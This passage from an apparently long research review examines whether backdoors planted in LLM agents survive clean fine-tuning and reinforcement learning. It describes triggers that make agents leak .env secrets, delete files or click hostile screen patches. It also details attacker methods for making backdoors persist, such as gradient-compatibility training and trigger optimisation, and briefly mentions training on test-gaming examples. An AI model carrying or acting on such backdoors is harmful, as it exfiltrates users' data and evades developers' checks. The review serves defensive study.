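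Planting the backdoor had lowered the share of correct steps on clean tasks from 74.9% to 71.3%, and clean fine-tuning raised it to 73.9%. Fine-tuning therefore recovered almost three-quarters of the lost accuracy but removed less than a twentieth of the attack's success. Luo and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate and then fine-tunes the remaining network. The ASR was then 88.9%, slightly higher than after fine-tuning alone.

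*Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) reports a far larger drop in attack success after clean fine-tuning than any model showed in BadAgent. Its trigger requires both a phrase in the user's request and a condition that arises during the run, such as a pop-up on the screen or a particular earlier action. The agent then leaks information about the phone, deletes files or opens a malicious site in the background while continuing with the user's task. Fine-tuning on a 20% sample of clean data reduced attack success from 100% to about 81%. Fine-pruning, which also included clean fine-tuning, left it at 92%.

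The same study tried another kind of clean-data training, which teaches the model to prefer the correct action for each screen over a randomly drawn incorrect one. Attack success fell to 22.1% on the strict measure, which requires both the intended malicious function and the intended details. But the agent still chose the malicious function in 87.5% of triggered cases, usually with the wrong details. Whether that counts as removing the backdoor depends on the action, since a wrong web address might make an attack harmless, while a command to delete the wrong folder would still do damage.

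The most informative of the three studies, *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares backdoors in different parts of the model. It attacks visual grounding, the skill of finding the screen element that an instruction refers to. The trigger is a small patch of visual noise, which an attacker could hide in a product photo or a profile picture. When the patch is on screen, the agent clicks it instead of the intended element. In one example, an agent searching eBay for a laptop clicks the button to accept all cookies because the patch is on it.

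They planted the backdoor in Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, using about 6,500 poisoned examples, a tenth of the number of ordinary grounding examples. They trained every part of some models on the poisoned data, and froze either the vision part or the language part of others. They then trained adapters on the ordinary training data of two benchmarks, one of phone tasks and one of web tasks, to turn each model into an agent. The table shows the range of ASRs, in percent, across each benchmark's test sets after this clean fine-tuning.

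| Part trained on poisoned data | 2B, phone | 2B, web | 7B, phone | 7B, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 72.5–75.0 | 90.9–94.0 | 86.0–91.4 | 97.0–98.4 |
| Vision part only | 74.3–75.4 | 84.2–91.5 | 82.5–90.7 | 97.2–98.6 |
| Language part only | 8.8–16.8 | 14.3–53.0 | 50.0–60.9 | 79.1–82.9 |
| None | 0–3.1 | 4.3–6.1 | 0.8–2.6 | 5.7 |

Backdoors that involved the vision part mostly survived. Those confined to the language part persisted much less, and on phone tasks the one in the smaller model nearly disappeared. This is possibly because learning to carry out tasks mainly changes how a model chooses actions and hardly changes how it processes images. Developers also often attach adapters only to the language part, which would leave the attacker's changes to the vision part intact.

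However, the language-only backdoors were weaker from the start. Before the clean fine-tuning, their average ASR on a test of finding screen elements was 77% in the smaller model and 88% in the larger one, compared with 94% to 96% for the others. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of a backdoor's location from the effect of its initial strength. The tests before and after fine-tuning also used different tasks, so some of the fall in ASR may reflect the change of task rather than forgetting.

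A second experiment, by Ye and colleagues, avoids that last problem by using the same grounding test throughout. They trained the backdoored models further on clean grounding data, the same kind that had carried the poison. With 30% as much data as the original training, or between 20,000 and 30,000 examples, the ASR of a language-only backdoor fell from 80% to 40%. When the backdoor was in the vision part, even 50% as much data had little effect. Ye and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning when they built their agents, and they think it might make a model forget the trigger.

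## Does longer clean fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning remove the backdoor?

In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, longer and more forceful fine-tuning stopped the backdoor from working in most test cases, but the reinforcement learning that followed had almost no further effect. Before retraining, the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases for each of three models. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, it worked in 8 cases for the smallest model, 20 for the middle one and 7 for the largest. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the counts were 7, 20 and 8.

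Attack success fell during fine-tuning, whereas it stayed near or above 90% in BadAgent and *Malice in Agentland*. The training in those two papers was also very different.

### The agents, the backdoor and the data

The agents fix bugs in software projects. Each one receives a description of a problem and a copy of the code, then uses a scaffold called SWE-agent to read files, edit them and run commands until it submits a patch. The three models are Qwen coding models from Alibaba with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, though the largest uses only about 3 billion for any one token.

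The trigger is a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". It can appear in the problem description or in something the agent reads while working. The malicious action is a command that uploads the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, to the attacker's server. In one example, the agent opens a short script that prints random numbers. Its next command normally runs the script, but if a line of the script contains the comment, the agent uploads the .env file instead.

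Zhan and colleagues took their trajectories from SWE-smith, a public collection of bug-fixing tasks. They planted the backdoor using 2,304 tasks. The developer's clean set held 5,000 successful trajectories from 3,295 other tasks, and the test cases came from tasks in neither set. Keeping the tasks separate avoids a weakness of the earlier experiments, in which some models had probably already seen the clean examples. However, different bugs from the same software project could still appear in different sets.

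The clean fine-tuning was much heavier than in the customer-service test in *Malice in Agentland*. It ran for 3,000 updates of eight trajectories each, or nearly five passes through the clean set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was fifty times higher. Every example also came from the same kind of task as the test cases.

The reinforcement learning used 1,600 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with four attempts at each task. Over 150 steps, the two larger models made about 19,200 attempts and the smallest made about 4,800.

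### How much of the backdoor remained

The main test puts the trigger at a random point in a recorded run, as in the examples that planted the backdoor. A second test puts it at the first point where it could appear, so the agent has done very little before reading it. An attack succeeds only if the agent produces a valid tool call with the right file and server address; writing about the upload is not enough. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with 100 cases per figure.

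| Model | Random position, before retraining | Random, after fine-tuning | Random, after reinforcement learning | First position, after fine-tuning | First, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

None of the 100 matching cases without the trigger produced the upload at any point the researchers checked during reinforcement learning. The results show no clear trend with model size, since the smallest and largest models ended up with nearly equal results.

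The drop in ASR during fine-tuning doesn't seem to come from the models getting worse at using tools. The 7B model's ASR fell by 80 points, but it solved 20 of 300 benchmark tasks after the clean fine-tuning, up from 13 before.

An ASR of 7% or 20% still leaves an attacker with a useful backdoor, because one leak of a password file is enough. If encounters with the trigger were independent, the chance of at least one leak in ten encounters would be 52% at an ASR of 7% and 89% at an ASR of 20%. Real encounters are not independent, since an agent that ignores the comment in one file will probably ignore it in a similar one. But the test allows only one continuation after the trigger. In a live run, the comment would stay in the agent's context for many more steps, and the agent could upload the file at any of them.

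### How repeatable the drop is

The size of the drop varied widely between two versions of the experiment. Zhan and colleagues had previously run the same procedure with a looser division of the data, in which tasks could appear in more than one part. After clean fine-tuning, the 3B model's ASR was 49% in the looser version and 8% in the stricter one, while the 7B model's was 40% and 20%. With the trigger in the first position, the 7B model's ASR was 51% in the looser version and 2% in the stricter one.

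Shared data might explain the difference, although only two complete trajectories appeared in both the planting set and the clean set, and only one in both the planting set and the test set. Separate attempts at the same task could also have appeared in different sets, which might have made the test cases more familiar to the backdoored model. Alternatively, the result may depend heavily on small random differences in training, in which case the same attack and defence could plausibly produce either 8% or 49%. Repeating the stricter experiment several times with different random seeds would help to show which explanation is right.

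Experiments on chat models make that second possibility more believable. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers rebuilt the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment with Llama models that repeat a hostile phrase when they see a trigger. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared or greatly weakened early in clean fine-tuning, then returned as training continued. They call this "backdoor return" and could neither explain nor predict it. The ASR of the software agents also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so the figure at 3,000 updates depends partly on when training stopped.

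The chat-model experiments also suggest that the learning rate strongly affects how quickly retraining removes a backdoor. One kind of retraining removed the backdoor from 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of the learning rate. The learning rates for the software agents and the customer-service agent differed fiftyfold, which could explain much of the gap between their results, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

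### More training on old examples and on new ones

Zhan and colleagues also kept fine-tuning the 7B model to see whether the remaining 20% ASR would disappear. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 trajectories lowered it to 17%. By then the model had seen the clean set almost ten times. With 100 cases, a drop from 20 successes to 17 could easily be due to chance, so doubling the training may have had no effect.

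They then took a copy of the model from near the end of that run and trained it in two ways. One branch continued with the same trajectories, and its ASR stayed at 16% through 800 further updates. The other trained on 4,871 new trajectories from 3,826 new tasks, and its ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. That drop is far too large to be due to chance, though 2 successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

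New examples therefore seem to matter more than repetition. This supports the suspicion that familiar clean data helped the backdoors survive in BadAgent and in the web agents of *Malice in Agentland*.

However, novelty was not the only difference between the two branches. The new trajectories were all failed attempts to fix the bug, while the original ones were all successful. Failed attempts might contain more varied behaviour, or training on them might have made the model worse at fixing bugs. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many tasks it could solve afterwards. The branches also had different numbers of updates, but this matters less because the previous 3,100 updates on the old trajectories had changed the ASR by only three points.

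No one has tested yet whether several thousand new, successful trajectories would have the same effect. A test should also check whether the backdoor returns later. In the chat-model experiments, the researchers removed one backdoor by training the model to talk like a pirate, but it came back when they trained the model to talk normally again.

### Why a reward for finishing the task misses the backdoor

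GRPO gives each attempt in a group a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts to fix a bug earn rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Training then makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely, in the contexts where the agent took them.

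If the backdoor never activates during training, no attempt includes the upload, so this calculation does not include it either. The probability of the upload after the trigger can change only as a side effect of training on the ordinary actions, because the same weights produce both.

The reward would help little even if the trigger did appear. If the agent uploaded the file in the first and third of the four attempts above, training would make the upload more likely after the first and less likely after the third, for reasons unrelated to the upload. Over many tasks these effects would tend to cancel out, unless uploading the file made the agent more or less likely to fix the bug. If a very strong backdoor made the agent upload the file in all four attempts, the pressures for and against the upload would roughly cancel within each group, because the four advantages always add up to zero.

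This can't be the whole explanation. The clean trajectories didn't contain the trigger or the upload either, yet fine-tuning on them removed most of the attack's success. Fine-tuning must therefore have weakened the backdoor through side effects on shared weights, which leaves open why reinforcement learning had so little of the same effect.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changed the models much less than fine-tuning did. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate, and it made a twentieth as many updates. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate that it could have moved the weights only about one two-thousandth as far.

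Reinforcement learning may also preserve old behaviour better because the model learns from its own attempts, which consist of actions it was already fairly likely to take. In fine-tuning, it imitates trajectories from another source, which may include actions it would rarely have chosen. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on language models and robot-control models. At similar performance on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier knowledge and skills. The amount they forgot depended on how far their output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports more forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. These results concern useful abilities rather than backdoors, but a backdoor is also something the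 model learned earlier, and there is no particular reason to expect the new training to affect it differently.

The reinforcement learning that Zhan and colleagues used may not have changed their agents much. Out of 300 benchmark tasks, the number solved rose from 20 to 27 for the 7B model, stayed at 20 for the 3B model, and fell from 16 to 14 for the 30B model. Chance could explain all of these changes, so this experiment can't show much about whether more effective training would remove a backdoor.

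### Reinforcement learning that improved the agent

An experiment in *Malice in Agentland* avoids this problem because the reinforcement learning clearly worked. Boisvert and colleagues took their 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent, which had learned its backdoor from data that was 5% poisoned, and trained it with GRPO on 200 retail tasks without the trigger. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They did no clean fine-tuning between the poisoned training and the reinforcement learning.

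| Stage | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent completed about ten percentage points more of its tasks, a gain too large to be explained by chance, but it still leaked customer data almost every time the trigger appeared. The training tasks closely resembled the test tasks, so this is a reasonable test of whether training on the agent's ordinary tasks weakens the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the fact that the reward did not penalize the malicious action.

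As in BadAgent, a backdoor this strong could have weakened considerably without a visible change in the ASR. The software agents' ASRs of 7% or 20% had room to rise or fall, so a modest weakening of the backdoor should have produced fewer successes. The number of successes didn't fall, although a drop from 20% to 15% would have been hard to detect with 100 cases.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, found similar results in coding agents built on newer Qwen models. The ASR of a 4-billion-parameter model was 94.8% after they planted the backdoor, 95.5% after six steps of GRPO and 96.2% after twelve. For a 9-billion-parameter model, it was 84.1% before GRPO, 82.2% after twelve steps and 83.8% after twenty-two. The smaller model's average score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 24.1% to 35.6% over the same period, so the training did have an effect.

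This is weaker evidence about what a developer could achieve, because in their scenario the attacker runs the reinforcement learning before releasing the model, to repair the damage done by planting the backdoor. The training was also very short, and their method lets the attacker adjust the reward to protect the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also saw little change from GRPO when the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data. For their largest model, attack success was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training.

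Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding individual steps rather than only the outcome, so that training could penalise a malicious step in an otherwise successful run. This would help if the agent encountered the trigger during training. Otherwise there would be no malicious step to penalise, and the developer would first have to find a way to activate the backdoor.

### Whether reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor

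Zhan and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can raise the attack success rate. Their main example is the 30B model with the trigger in the first position, where the rate rose from 6% to 12%.

With 100 cases, 6 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 13%, and 12 successes with a rate of about 7% to 20%. The estimated rise of six points has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of two points to a rise of fourteen. If reinforcement learning had no effect and the two sets of cases were independent, a difference of at least six points would appear about one time in five.

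Zhan and colleagues used the same 100 cases before and after. This can make the comparison more precise, but only if one knows which cases changed, and they report only the totals. If all six original successes remained and six new ones appeared, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If one success disappeared and seven appeared, the figure would be about 7%.

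The rise from 6% to 12% was also the largest of six changes for the ordinary backdoor. The other five were a drop of one point, a rise of one point and three cases of no change. The largest of six changes will often look like an effect even when there is none, so this rise is not good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors.

The looser version of the experiment provides a stronger example, with the 7B model's ASR rising from 51% to 70% when the trigger was in the first position. Even treating the cases as independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But this is the largest of the paper's 17 comparisons, including those for a backdoor that the researchers had strengthened to survive retraining, so luck may have contributed. Similar conditions also showed little or no increase. The same model's ASR rose by only three or four points with the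 trigger at random positions, and the 7B model in the stricter version stayed at 2%.

A real increase in ASR wouldn't necessarily mean a stronger link between the trigger and the upload. The test counts only valid tool calls, so ASR could rise just because the agent got better at writing commands. Sleeper Agents gives both chance and improved ability as possible explanations for why one of its models inserted slightly more vulnerable code after reinforcement learning. Improved ability is a less plausible explanation for the 30B software agent, which solved no more tasks afterwards than before. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism or whether the increases would happen again.

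Testing several hundred cases per condition would narrow the ranges, and repeating the training runs would show whether reinforcement learning tends to raise the ASR or changes it in no consistent direction.

### The damage that ordinary testing would have revealed

A backdoored model is a threat only if a developer chooses to build on it, and developers probably wouldn't have chosen the 30B model. The table shows how many of the 300 bug-fixing tasks each model solved in SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark.

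| Model | Original model | With the backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 7B | 0 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 30B | 101 | 20 | 16 | 14 |

Planting the backdoor reduced the 30B model's performance on this benchmark by four-fifths. A developer who compared it with the freely available original would have noticed immediately. The developer's own training then made the model slightly worse, if anything, giving the developer another reason to abandon it. The 30B results therefore show how retraining affects a backdoor in a badly damaged model, whereas a more careful attacker would release a much less damaged one.

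The smaller models would have raised no such suspicion, because the backdoored versions would have looked like an improvement to a developer. The original versions solved nothing, possibly because the researchers left out the optional demonstration of how to format tool calls. The data that planted the backdoor included thousands of normal bug-fixing steps, which presumably taught these models how to work as agents.

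It is unclear how much of the 30B model's decline came from the backdoor. The original model was already a capable agent, and imitating trajectories from a different source may have overwritten skills from its own, much more extensive training. Its failure to recover during clean fine-tuning on similar trajectories supports this explanation. Fine-tuning the original 30B model on the same data without the trigger or the upload would have separated the two causes, but Zhan and colleagues don't report such a test.

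The damage is not always this large. When Syros and colleagues planted their backdoors, scores on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, fell from 42.9% to 38.1% for the 4B model and from 54.3% to 47.4% for the 9B model. A developer could easily mistake drops of this size for the ordinary side effects of someone else's fine-tuning.

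## Why do some backdoors survive clean fine-tuning when others fade?

In the most detailed explanation so far, Zhan and colleagues propose that a backdoor's survival depends on how firmly the released model links the trigger to the malicious action, and on whether the weight changes from clean training happen to support or undermine that link. When they strengthened the link and made those weight changes more supportive of it, the attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74% in their 7-billion-parameter coding agent. This helps explain why one backdoor outlasts another in the same model. It explains less well why their ordinary backdoor mostly disappeared while those in the earlier studies did not, because the studies differ in too many other ways.

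### How clean data can reach a backdoor

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so clean fine-tuning can change a backdoor only through weights that the model also uses for ordinary input. If the model used entirely separate weights for a backdoor, clean fine-tuning would hardly affect it, no matter how long the training lasted.

A small part of a backdoor can be stored in weights used only for the trigger's tokens. A language model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings of tokens missing from its training data. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, therefore used rare letter pairs such as "cf" as triggers in models that classify reviews and messages. They expected fine-tuning to overwrite a trigger made of common words. The words in the coding agents' trigger,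 "TEST MODE", probably appear fairly often in ordinary code, so fine-tuning is more likely to change their embeddings.

Much of the rest of a backdoor seems to use weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. In its experiments, the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that matter most when the trigger is present overlapped strongly with those that matter most when the model reads ordinary text in that language. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites this as a possible reason why backdoors are hard to remove, since the trigger takes over components that the model needs anyway. But clean training can also alter the backdoor through these shared components, so the overlap could help the backdoor survive or weaken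 it, depending on the direction in which the clean data push the shared weights.

### What one step of clean training does

Zhan and colleagues measure a backdoor by the model's loss, or negative log-probability, on the whole malicious action when the trigger is present, averaged over triggered examples. A low loss means a strong backdoor. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. A step of clean training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the clean loss:

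new weights = old weights − learning rate × clean gradient

If the step is small, each weight changes the backdoor loss by roughly the size of its move times its entry in the backdoor gradient. Adding this up over all the weights gives

change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot stands for the inner product, which means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the inner product is positive, a step that improves the model on its clean task also makes the malicious action more likely. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the model can learn its new task with almost no effect on the backdoor.

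Suppose a model has only two weights, the backdoor gradient is (3, 4), the learning rate is 0.01 and the backdoor loss is 0.5. The table shows one step of training on each of two clean datasets.

| | Clean data that weaken the backdoor | Clean data that reinforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gradient | (2, −4) | (2, 1) |
| Change in the weights | (−0.02, +0.04) | (−0.02, −0.01) |
| Inner product | 3×2 + 4×(−4) = −10 | 3×2 + 4×1 = +10 |
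| Backdoor loss | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| Probability of the malicious action | 61% → 55% | 61% → 67% |

Neither dataset contains the trigger, and both move the first weight in the same direction, which helps the backdoor slightly. Their overall effects on the backdoor are opposite because they move the second weight in opposite directions.

Kurita and colleagues derived the same relation in 2020 and designed an attack that penalises negative inner products between the two gradients while planting the backdoor. In one test, the attacker planted a backdoor using one set of film reviews and the victim fine-tuned on another. Ordinary poisoning then made the victim's model misclassify only 14.5% of negative reviews containing the trigger, compared with 99.8% for the new method. But in the three other tests on the same task, ordinary poisoning had a 100% success rate after fine-tuning, so the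 two gradients don't always conflict enough to remove the backdoor.

### Strength and compatibility

This relation suggests two properties of a released model that might predict survival. Zhan and colleagues define strength, S, as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss (with a tiny constant added to the loss so that the logarithm always exists). They define gradient compatibility, C, as

C = (backdoor gradient · clean gradient) ÷ length of the backdoor gradient

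In the example above, the backdoor gradient has length 5, so C is −2 for the first dataset and +2 for the second.

The ordinary backdoor in the 7B coding model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.000018 and a 99.998% probability of the malicious action. The version built to survive clean fine-tuning had a strength of 14.3, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.0000006 and a probability of 99.99994%. Both would succeed almost every time, so no practical number of test cases would reveal a difference in their attack success rates.

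The difference matters more when expressed as odds. The ordinary backdoor favoured the malicious action by about 54,000 to 1, and the strengthened one by about 1.6 million to 1. When a model is this confident, the gradient of the backdoor loss shrinks along with the loss, so a clean fine-tuning step tends to divide the odds by some factor rather than subtract a fixed amount of probability. If clean training kept halving the odds, the ordinary backdoor would reach even odds after about 16 halvings and the strengthened one after about 21. Real training is less regular, but the attack success rate could stay near 100% through most of the halvings and then drop fairly quickly.

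To test the two properties, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model by adding two adapters to it in different proportions. They trained one adapter mainly to change strength and the other mainly to change compatibility. They then put every variant through the same clean fine-tuning at least twice.

When compatibility was close to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest variants to up to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of nearly equal strength, in one group at about 13 and another at about 14.6, ASR generally rose with compatibility, with some reversals. Compatibility also seems hard to change by accident, since adding random adapters of the same size hardly altered it.

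This is good evidence that strength and compatibility are associated with survival, but weaker evidence that each has its own causal effect. Neither adapter affected only the property it was meant to change, and both could have changed other things about the model. Some of the trajectories used to train the adapters also appeared in the developer's clean set, because the experiment used the looser division of the data. The researchers also calculated compatibility from the developer's clean data, which a real attacker would not have.

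### A backdoor built to survive

An attacker can still try to increase both properties by using similar data. Zhan and colleagues' method, PersistBD, trains an already backdoored model further before release. This training aims to make the malicious action even more likely after the trigger, make ordinary bug-fixing updates less likely to work against the backdoor, and preserve normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. The trigger stays the same. In place of the developer's data, the attacker uses ordinary bug-fixing trajectories, which in this experiment came from entirely different tasks.

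In the table, each cell shows the ordinary backdoor first and the strengthened one second. ASRs are for triggers at random positions.

| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% | 7% → 22% |
| 7B | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% | 20% → 76% |
| 30B | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% | 8% → 36% |

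With 100 test cases, chance is unlikely to explain any of the three gains. The method also raised the ASR after fine-tuning in the looser version of the experiment, from 40% to 80% in the 7B model and from 49% to 74% in the 3B model. In the stricter version, the 7B agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with the strengthened backdoor as with the ordinary one. After clean fine-tuning, it solved 23 of 300 tasks with the strengthened backdoor and 20 with the ordinary one. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27 with either.

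However, strength and compatibility did not predict how much of the backdoor would survive in a given model. The strengthened 30B model had the highest values of both, but its ASR after fine-tuning was half that of the 7B model. All three strengthened models had positive compatibility, so a step of clean training should have reinforced their backdoors, yet fine-tuning weakened them. The measures seem more useful for comparing versions of the same model than for comparing different models.

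One reason is that the relation between the gradients holds only for a very small step from the released weights. The developer made 3,000 updates, and both gradients change as the weights move, so a backdoor that starts out compatible with clean training may become incompatible a few hundred updates later. The approximation also leaves out effects that grow with the square of the step size, which matter more at high learning rates. The attacker's stand-in data may also have pushed the weights in a somewhat different direction than the developer's data did. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can't predict the full course of fine-tuning or the effects of reinforcement learning.

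The strengthened backdoor was also easier to notice at release. The 7B model produced the malicious command in 5% of test cases that had no trigger. Each test case covers only one step of a run, so an agent with an independent 5% chance of uploading the password file at every step would do so at least once in 64% of 20-step runs. A developer who watched the agent's network traffic for an afternoon would probably catch it. The model also solved only 3 of the 300 benchmark tasks before the developer's training, compared with 13 for the model with the ordinary backdoor. No false triggers appeared in the checks during the later reinforcement learning, so a developer who tested only the finished agent could have missed the earlier ones.

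Zhan and colleagues also removed each of the three aims in turn from the 7B version. Without the aim of increasing strength, S fell to 5.5 and the ASR after clean fine-tuning was 5%, lower than for the ordinary backdoor. At a strength of 5.5, the probability of the malicious action is still about 99.6%, so this backdoor would have looked almost perfect before fine-tuning.

Removing either of the other two aims produced a model that misbehaved on most clean inputs, with a false trigger rate of 99% without the compatibility aim and 87% without the aim of preserving normal behaviour. In both cases, compatibility was negative and the ASR reached zero during the first pass through the clean data. This would be expected if the model uploads the file on clean inputs, because every clean example then trains directly against the upload. These two results show that a backdoor needs to be selective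 to survive, but they don't show how much compatibility matters for a backdoor that is already selective.

### Choosing a trigger that clean training protects

An attacker can also search for a trigger, in this case a string of tokens, for which the gradient of the backdoor loss points in a similar direction to the gradient of the clean loss, and then plant the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach P-Trojan. The models in the paper have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and don't use tools. The clean task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger makes the model refuse to answer.

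Cosine similarity measures how closely the gradients align, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the smallest model, an ordinary trigger of rare tokens had a similarity of 0.20, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

A similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so under the simple relation, clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too. However, Cui and colleagues calculated these gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of each token rather than its weights, and the similarity could have a different sign for the weights. As with the coding agents, the measure ranked the two backdoors correctly but did not predict whether each would strengthen or weaken.

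A more informative comparison is with triggers chosen simply to be easy to learn, which also had an ASR of 100% at release in all three models. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, their ASRs were 91%, 4% and 77%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100% each time. Again, a perfect ASR at release was a poor predictor of survival. But two backdoors with an ASR of 100% can still differ in strength, and the researchers didn't measure that difference, so P-Trojan's advantage may not come entirely from alignment.

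Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model further on mathematics and programming. Without film reviews in the training data, its accuracy on reviews fell to 81% and the backdoor's ASR to 67%. When they mixed some clean reviews back in, a common way to stop a model forgetting old skills, accuracy was 88% and ASR was 100%. Clean examples of the attacked task therefore helped this backdoor survive, whereas in the coding agents they removed most of the ordinary backdoor. Clean data that closely resemble the triggered inputs can apparently either preserve or weaken a backdoor.

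Zhan and colleagues tried the P-Trojan approach on their 7B coding agent with the looser data split. After clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary trigger, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 80% with PersistBD alone and 100% with the two methods combined. The optimised trigger is a jumble of English fragments and Chinese characters, which a programmer would be much more likely to notice in a code file than an ordinary comment.

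*BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a similar result for models that match images with text. Its bound implies that clean fine-tuning won't reduce attack success if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough. The second condition matters because the agent studies used very different learning rates.

### When adding clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also help create a backdoor if used in the same training as the poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned the original model on these lists, and it never answered in German, whether or not a user gave the name Michael.

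Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael and never for anyone else. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the longer training was not responsible. The kind of clean data also mattered, because the model did not answer in German when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers.

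Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear what the German style goes with. The name Michael and the number-list task always appear together, and training tends to attach the style to the task, which is the larger feature of the input. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the style, so the style becomes attached to the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

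strength of the trait after the trigger = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q×n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the result for 5,000 poisoned examples is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

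The effect extends beyond harmless quirks. The researchers also trained a model on examples of gaming a test, with an instruction to do so. Mixing in clean examples that had a normal instruction raised the share of misaligned answers under the original instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

The clean and poisoned examples here were in the same training set, so this result does not show that clean fine-tuning strengthens an existing backdoor. Nor does it show why the smaller customer-service agent in *Malice in Agentland* leaked data more often after clean fine-tuning, because that agent saw its clean airline examples only after the poisoned training had ended. The effect is more relevant to how attackers plant backdoors. For instance, the paired examples used to train the coding agents would have tied the malicious action to the trigger rather than to bug fixing in general. The resulting backdoor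 is more selective, so there is less for the developer's clean data to correct.

It also means that a developer can't make a suspicious dataset safe by diluting it with clean data, and that testing the dataset on its own might miss the danger. But Clarke and colleagues tested only two fairly small language models, mostly with adapters, and a small image classifier. When they fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller language model, the German answers usually disappeared again in later passes through the data.

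### Why the agent studies disagree

None of these mechanisms fully explains why the results of the main agent experiments conflict. The table compares Wang and colleagues' command-line and shopping agents, the customer-service and web agents from *Malice in Agentland*, and Zhan and colleagues' coding agents with the ordinary backdoor.

| | Command-line and shopping | Customer service | Web | Coding |
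|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after clean fine-tuning | 90–100% | above 90% | 100% | 7–20% |
| Clean data | about 58 or 105 trajectories | 1,000–5,000 examples, 70 of them airline tasks | cleaned version of a set of 45,000 page-and-action pairs | 5,000 trajectories |
| Amount of retraining | not reported, adapter only | 2 passes, about 60–310 updates | 2 passes, about 700 updates if they used the whole set | nearly 5 passes, 3,000 updates |
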